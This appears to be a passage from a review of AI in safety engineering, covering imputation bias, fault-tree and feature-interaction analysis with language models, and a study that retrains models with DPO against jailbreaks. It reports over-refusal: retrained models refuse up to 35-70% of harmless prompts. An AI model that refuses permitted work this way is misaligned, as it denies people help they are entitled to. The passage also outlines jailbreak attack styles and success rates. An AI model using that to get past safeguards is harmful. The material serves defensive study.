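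The simplest form of imputation replaces a missing value with the average. For example, a hypothetical patient has a body mass index (BMI) of 41, but she missed her last check-ups, so her record has no BMI and the software enters the average of 31. Suppose the model calculates her percentage risk as 10 + 1.5 × (BMI − 25) and reports 30% or more as high. Her real BMI would give 34%, but the clinician sees "low risk" because the average gives 19%.

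K-nearest-neighbour imputation fills the gap using similar patients instead. If the five people most like her in age and blood sugar have BMIs of 36, 38, 39, 40 and 42, the software enters 39 and her risk comes out at 31%, which is high. Ryan Conmy and colleagues chose bag imputation, which trains models to predict each missing value from the rest of the record. They expected it to introduce less bias than using the average. They also objected that earlier comparisons of these methods covered only the model's performance, not the harm that different errors could do.

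The invented woman's data has a gap when the clinician uses the model, whereas the 2023 study dealt with gaps in the training data. If those gaps are filled with the average, two patients with unrecorded BMIs of 41 and 22 both enter training as 31, and the model may then perform poorly for people at either end of the range.

### Which patients bear the errors

To find possible harms, the team used a Hazop analysis, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers consider what guidewords such as "no", "more" and "early" could mean for a system. They concentrated on BMI, which had the most weight in the model's predictions. For "no", they considered that an ethnic group with a higher genetic risk of hypertension might be missing from the training data. For "more", the data might include too many patients with high BMI, which would make predictions less accurate for thinner people. For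 "early", BMI values could be out of date by the time of diagnosis, so the model would underestimate the risk.

Imputation can't repair the absence of a whole group, because there are no records to fill in. The team's other countermeasures include having experts review the database, showing the clinician similar patients from the training data, and talking with the patient. They acknowledge that reviewing such a large database manually would be difficult, and that hiding the similar patients' identities could make the examples less useful.

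A gap in a patient's record may also be informative. The team's clinical expert pointed out that a patient may have missed appointments because of another illness. Once software has filled the gap, the record looks like that of someone who attended. Marking every imputed value on the clinician's screen would at least show which data were missing.

A single performance figure can hide all of this. For example, a model might be wrong for 5% of 900 patients from a well-recorded group and for 25% of 100 patients from a poorly recorded one. It would make 70 errors in 1,000 cases and be 93% accurate overall, even though patients in the second group would be five times as likely to get a wrong answer. The University of York reports that its researchers hope the Bradford system will help people of South Asian heritage, for whom earlier diagnosis and treatment are critical. A patient wrongly classed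 as low risk would miss that benefit.

Comparing error rates between groups would reveal the problem in the example, but Katell, Polo and colleagues (2024), including Habli, consider statistical measures too narrow a basis for fairness. They propose an assurance framework that covers the whole life of an AI system. For the diabetes predictor, this could mean finding out why some patients miss appointments before deciding how to fill in the missing data.

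The 2023 study gives no error rates, either overall or by group. It concludes that combining imputation with safety analysis is an effective way to identify and mitigate risks. The analysis did identify plausible hazards, but nobody measured whether the countermeasures reduced errors. The study also warns that some of the 20 inputs may be results of hypertension rather than early signs of it. A model that relied on those inputs would score well on old records by recognising people who were already ill. The study left a comparison of how different models and imputation methods affect bias for later work, and the subtitle of the Stockholm paper, "performance and ethical implications", suggests that the team went on to do it.

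### What counts as evidence

The diabetes predictor also shows how much the three approaches differ. Pintz and colleagues look for a score that an outsider can reproduce. Trying to reproduce it would expose an inflated score caused by a quirk in the developer's code. But if the test records came from the same clinics as the training records, they would have the same gaps, and the auditor would reproduce a misleading score.

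Work on pixel defects examines what happens when an input is faulty. A medical version could delete the BMI from complete records, let the software impute it, and count how often the prediction changes and for which patients. Hazop relies on expert judgement instead. It can cover patients who are absent from the data, but it doesn't show how common an error is.

The deletion test would take little effort and would measure what happened to the invented 58-year-old woman. Its results would probably be too optimistic, because the patients with complete records are mostly those who keep their appointments.

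## Can generative AI help with safety analysis, and can it be made safer itself?

Hazard analysis methods such as Hazop depend on what the experts in the room think of. Two of the Stockholm papers use generative AI to look for dangers that engineers might miss. A third is about language models themselves, which may give harmful answers if a user words a request in a certain way.

### One missing cause in a fault tree

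Fault tree analysis, which began at Bell Laboratories, works backwards from a failure. An engineer writes the unwanted event at the top of a diagram and its possible causes underneath, then looks for the causes of those causes, down to faults in single components. Gates join the levels. With an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the causes below it happen, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough.

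Suppose a driver-assistance system fails if both of its sensors fail or if its controller fails. Over some period, each sensor has a 0.001 chance of failing, independently of the other, and the controller has a 0.00001 chance. Ignoring the tiny chance that everything fails at once, the total is:

P = (0.001 × 0.001) + 0.00001 = 0.000011

Now suppose both sensors share a power supply that has a 0.0001 chance of failing, and the engineer has overlooked it. The true figure is 0.000111, about ten times the engineer's figure.

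The omission also distorts priorities, because it makes improving the controller look more worthwhile than it is. Halving the controller's failure rate cuts the total from 111 in a million to 106, but the incomplete tree shows a cut from 11 to 6.

Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, propose using a large language model to find such gaps. They describe building fault trees by hand as slow and error-prone. Their model only suggests new sub-causes for an existing tree. The human analyst still drives the analysis, which Shentu and Trapp consider essential. Their test case is a lane keeping assist system, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane.

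For example, an analyst might have traced "the car leaves its lane and nothing corrects it" to a failed camera or a failed steering motor. A model could suggest worn road markings, low sun or a loss of power. The analyst would have to decide whether each suggestion is realistic, whether the tree already covers it under another name, and where it belongs.

Adding the missing cause in the wrong place can undo the benefit of finding it. If the engineer in the worked example adds the power fault as a cause of only one sensor's failure, that sensor's failure probability rises to 0.0011 and the total goes from 0.000011 to 0.0000111. The tree now includes the missing cause, but the total is still ten times too low.

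Shentu and Trapp's abstract names no language model and reports no scores or errors. It presents the lane keeping case as a demonstration that generative AI can extend a fault tree's "coverage and completeness". Extending coverage is fairly easy to show, since any valid new cause does it, but completeness is much harder because nobody has a full list of causes to compare the tree with. A good test would give two groups of engineers the same system, with faults known to the organisers, and let only one group use the model. The organisers could then compare how many faults each group found, how long each took and how many wrong suggestions each accepted.

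### Why not let the model draw the whole tree?

In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) asked public chatbots for a fault tree for a lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. Google's Gemini first returned links to existing research, then described a standard fault tree with no reference to lidar. OpenAI's ChatGPT explained in detail how to do the analysis and drew a diagram, which Shetiya and colleagues found unreadable.

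Part of that failure was in drawing, which is little evidence of whether the models understood the sensor. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by writing fault trees as structured text. It contains 126 trees from different fields, with an average of 140 nodes each. A model has to use a tree to locate all the root causes of a malfunction and suggest remedies within a limited number of turns. The failures came mainly from poor planning. The benchmark tests whether a model can use an existing tree, so a good score wouldn't show that it can build a complete one.

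Trapp gave a more basic reason for caution in Hengl's *Interview with Mario Trapp and Florian Geissler*. A chatbot's answers can be inconsistent or completely wrong, and it is often hard to check whether they are based on facts, so using one in safety work can create more work than it saves. Fraunhofer IKS's response is the Safety Companion, an assistant that combines a company's own documents with conventional safety analyses, development models and simulations. The institute's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* adds that a single prompt often produces output that is inconsistently structured and hard to trace. An auditor who finds "loss of power" in a list needs to know which part of the design it refers to and why someone included it.

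Keeping a person in charge helps only if the person can catch the model's mistakes. An engineer who accepts nine good suggestions in a row may look less carefully at the tenth, or stop looking for causes the model did not suggest. Zafar, Carella and Mata, also of Fraunhofer IKS, treated the language model as a possible source of hazards and analysed how it could mislead an engineer. They found risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it. They recommend validating the tool and training the engineers, but say that empirical research still has to show how well these measures work.

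In the slides *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, Ramesh (2025), a researcher at General Motors, describes two options. One is to "hide behind the human" by making the engineer fully responsible for whatever the model produces. The other is to have an independent checker verify the outputs as they appear. Ramesh argues that this is feasible because checking an answer is simpler than producing one. That is true for some questions about a fault tree, such as whether the arithmetic is right or whether two branches share a component, but not for whether anything is missing.

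By 2026 researchers were giving language models more of the work. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) describes using a language model to read a diagram of a system, pick out the components and signals, predict how each could fail and estimate the risk. People then validate the result. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each component and works up to the consequences, the opposite direction to a fault tree. In the worked example, it would reach the power supply because the power supply is on the diagram. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a survey of possible uses across the whole engineering process, says that rapid improvement has made language models attractive for almost every task, but that they still make errors and their output may not be good enough for safety-critical systems. The tools had improved a good deal since the lidar experiment,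 but there was still reason to keep an engineer involved.

### Two safe functions that are unsafe together

A fault tree normally starts from something breaking. But a car can also become dangerous when everything works as designed, if two functions give conflicting commands. Engineers call this a feature interaction.

For example, a car might have adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed when the road is clear, and automatic emergency braking. The car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, when a pedestrian steps out. Emergency braking commands a deceleration of 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 14² / (2 × 8), or about 12.3 m. At the same moment, the vehicle in front changes lanes, so the cruise control commands an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² to get back to its set speed. If the software adds the two commands, the car slows at only 6.5 m/s² and needs 15.1 m to stop. With emergency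 braking alone, the car would stop before reaching a pedestrian 13 m away, but with both functions on, it would hit them at about 19 km/h.

Each function would pass its own tests. Once engineers know about this conflict, they can fix it by giving emergency braking priority. Finding such conflicts is hard because there are so many combinations to check. Twenty functions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a conflict may appear only at a certain speed or on a certain kind of road.

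*Uncovering Unsafe Feature Interactions in Vehicle Control Using Generative AI and Digital Twins* is by Laure Millet, Justin Kernot, Arun Adiththan, S. Ramesh, Rami Debouk and Jeffrey Joyce. S. Ramesh almost certainly also wrote the General Motors slides, which list feature interaction among the safety tasks for which the company's researchers were exploring language models in July 2025. The paper has no abstract on researchr, so what follows is the general logic of combining generative AI with digital twins. The team's procedure and the unsafe cases it uncovered may differ.

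The generative model can read descriptions of the functions and propose situations in which two of them might conflict. The digital twin, here a simulated vehicle, then runs each situation, and a fixed rule, such as "the car must stop before it reaches the pedestrian", determines whether the run was safe. This follows the division of labour Ramesh recommends, in which the model produces ideas and something more dependable checks them.

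The arrangement handles false alarms well. Suppose the model proposes 200 conflicts, of which 10 are real, and each simulation takes a minute. The digital twin would test them all in a little over three hours and rule out the 190 false ones, so no engineer would have to read those. But if the car has 12 real conflicts, the two that the model missed are never simulated, and the results contain no sign of them.

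A simulation may also fail to show a real conflict. In the pedestrian example, a digital twin whose designers assumed that the brakes always override the engine would stop the car in time. The risk is greater if a generative model also helps to build the simulator. *Generative AI in Simulation-Based Test Environments for Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sadrnezhaad's study of industrial views, lists accurate digital twins and new test scenarios among the hopes for generative AI, and simulation fidelity, over-reliance and traceability among the worries. If engineers use the same model to choose the tests and to build the simulated car, an error about how the brakes work could hide the conflict in both.

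The rule for judging a run can also be a problem. "Stop before the pedestrian" is clear, but for many situations nobody can say exactly what the car should do. Joyce and Millet of Critical Systems Labs were scheduled to speak about metamorphic testing at a Fraunhofer IKS (2025) conference that November. This method can avoid the problem by comparing two related runs instead of judging one on its own. If the car brakes harder when the pedestrian is two metres further away, something is probably wrong, even if nobody knows the ideal braking force.

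### Training a model on its own unsafe answers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies that use somebody else's model can't rebuild it from scratch, but they can train it a little further if they have its weights. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center investigated how little extra training is enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. They released the paper as a preprint in February 2025.

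They used direct preference optimisation (DPO). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to get high scores. DPO skips the scoring model and learns directly from examples that consist of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The standard formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

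loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here x is the request, y₊ the safe answer and y₋ the unsafe one. The model in training assigns an answer probability π, and the original model assigned it probability π₀. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the safe answer rises relative to that of the unsafe one, compared with the original model.

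At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. With β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, because a smaller shift is enough to bring the loss down.

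To build the training examples, the team collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and sorted them into 27 topics. They combined each request with 20 styles of attack, which gave 61,830 prompts in all. They then ran each model on the training prompts and kept the ones it answered unsafely. Those unsafe answers served as the rejected answers, and two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, supplied the safe ones. Each model trained on between 2,153 and 6,410 of its own failures.

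The four models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their makers had already given all four safety training, including DPO.

### How much safer, and against what?

The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%, apparently meaning percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, except with the small Qwen model, which improved steadily as the data grew. The amount of data mattered more than the variety of topics and attacks in it.

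Model family mattered more than size. The bigger models were clearly safer before the extra training, but after only 1,000 training examples, the small Llama model was safer than a Qwen model nine times its size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the makers' technical reports.

All of these tests used topics and attack styles that were absent from the training data, which makes them much better tests than repeating the training attacks. According to the abstract, the most successful style got through only about 5% of the time after training. But the unseen attacks were less varied than this suggests, because seven of the nine test styles are variants from a single source and another comes from the same family as two of the training styles. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. If each attempt had an independent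 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken them. The percentages probably don't apply to those newer models, because the team found that each model had its own weaknesses, even within a family. The procedure should transfer better, since it starts by finding where a particular model fails.

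The measurements depend on another language model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Five of the paper's authors checked it on 1,000 answers, with three of them rating each answer. Llama Guard did slightly worse than a human rater, which is still respectable for a task on which people often differ. Leaving out cases that the raters marked as uncertain, they agreed with Llama Guard 78% of the time on average. Counted pair by pair, they agreed with each other (3 × 726 + 247) / 3,000, or 81%, of the time, based on the breakdown in the paper's appendix: all three agreed on 726 answers, two of the three on 247 and none on 27. The paper describes the 78% as higher than the agreement among the raters, which it gives as 75%, but that figure appears to count only answers on which all three agreed, a stricter standard than agreement between one rater and the program.

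Llama Guard also helped select the safe answers for training, although the authors reviewed them. If it wrongly accepts certain kinds of harmful answers, the training may encourage them and the test may count them as safe. The independent testing that Pintz and colleagues call for would need a different judge here.

### The price in money and usefulness

Renting the hardware for the largest of the main training runs would have cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. These figures exclude preparing the data and testing the models. Across the project, 270 training runs took 45 hours, while the safety evaluations took 1,029 hours and used twice as much energy. A company that copies the recipe could skip most of the experiments but would still need to test its own model.

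The training barely changed the models' scores on a group of multiple-choice and similar benchmarks. On questions that called for written answers, the large Llama model's ROUGE score dropped sharply. ROUGE measures how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, so a change of style can lower it even if the content is right. But after about 4,000 examples, the same model was also refusing more than 20% of a set of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. The other three models stayed roughly stable at this scale.

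The small Llama model did the same with far more data, refusing up to 35% of the harmless prompts and up to 70% of a harder set at 50,000 examples. The large Qwen model's refusals hardly changed, even at 100,000 examples. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer that began with "I'm sorry" and then helped would count as a refusal.

Needless refusals would be a particular nuisance for safety engineers, because their questions can look much like a saboteur's. Someone building a fault tree may need to ask how a car's brakes could fail without warning, or what could make a chemical tank explode.

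One possible remedy is to mix ordinary questions and helpful answers into the training data, so that refusals aren't the only examples of good answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tried mixtures with 25%, 50% and 75% ordinary data and advise against them, because every mixture left the model easier to attack. Their comparison measured only how often attacks succeeded, so a mixture might still be worthwhile for a model that has started refusing legitimate requests.
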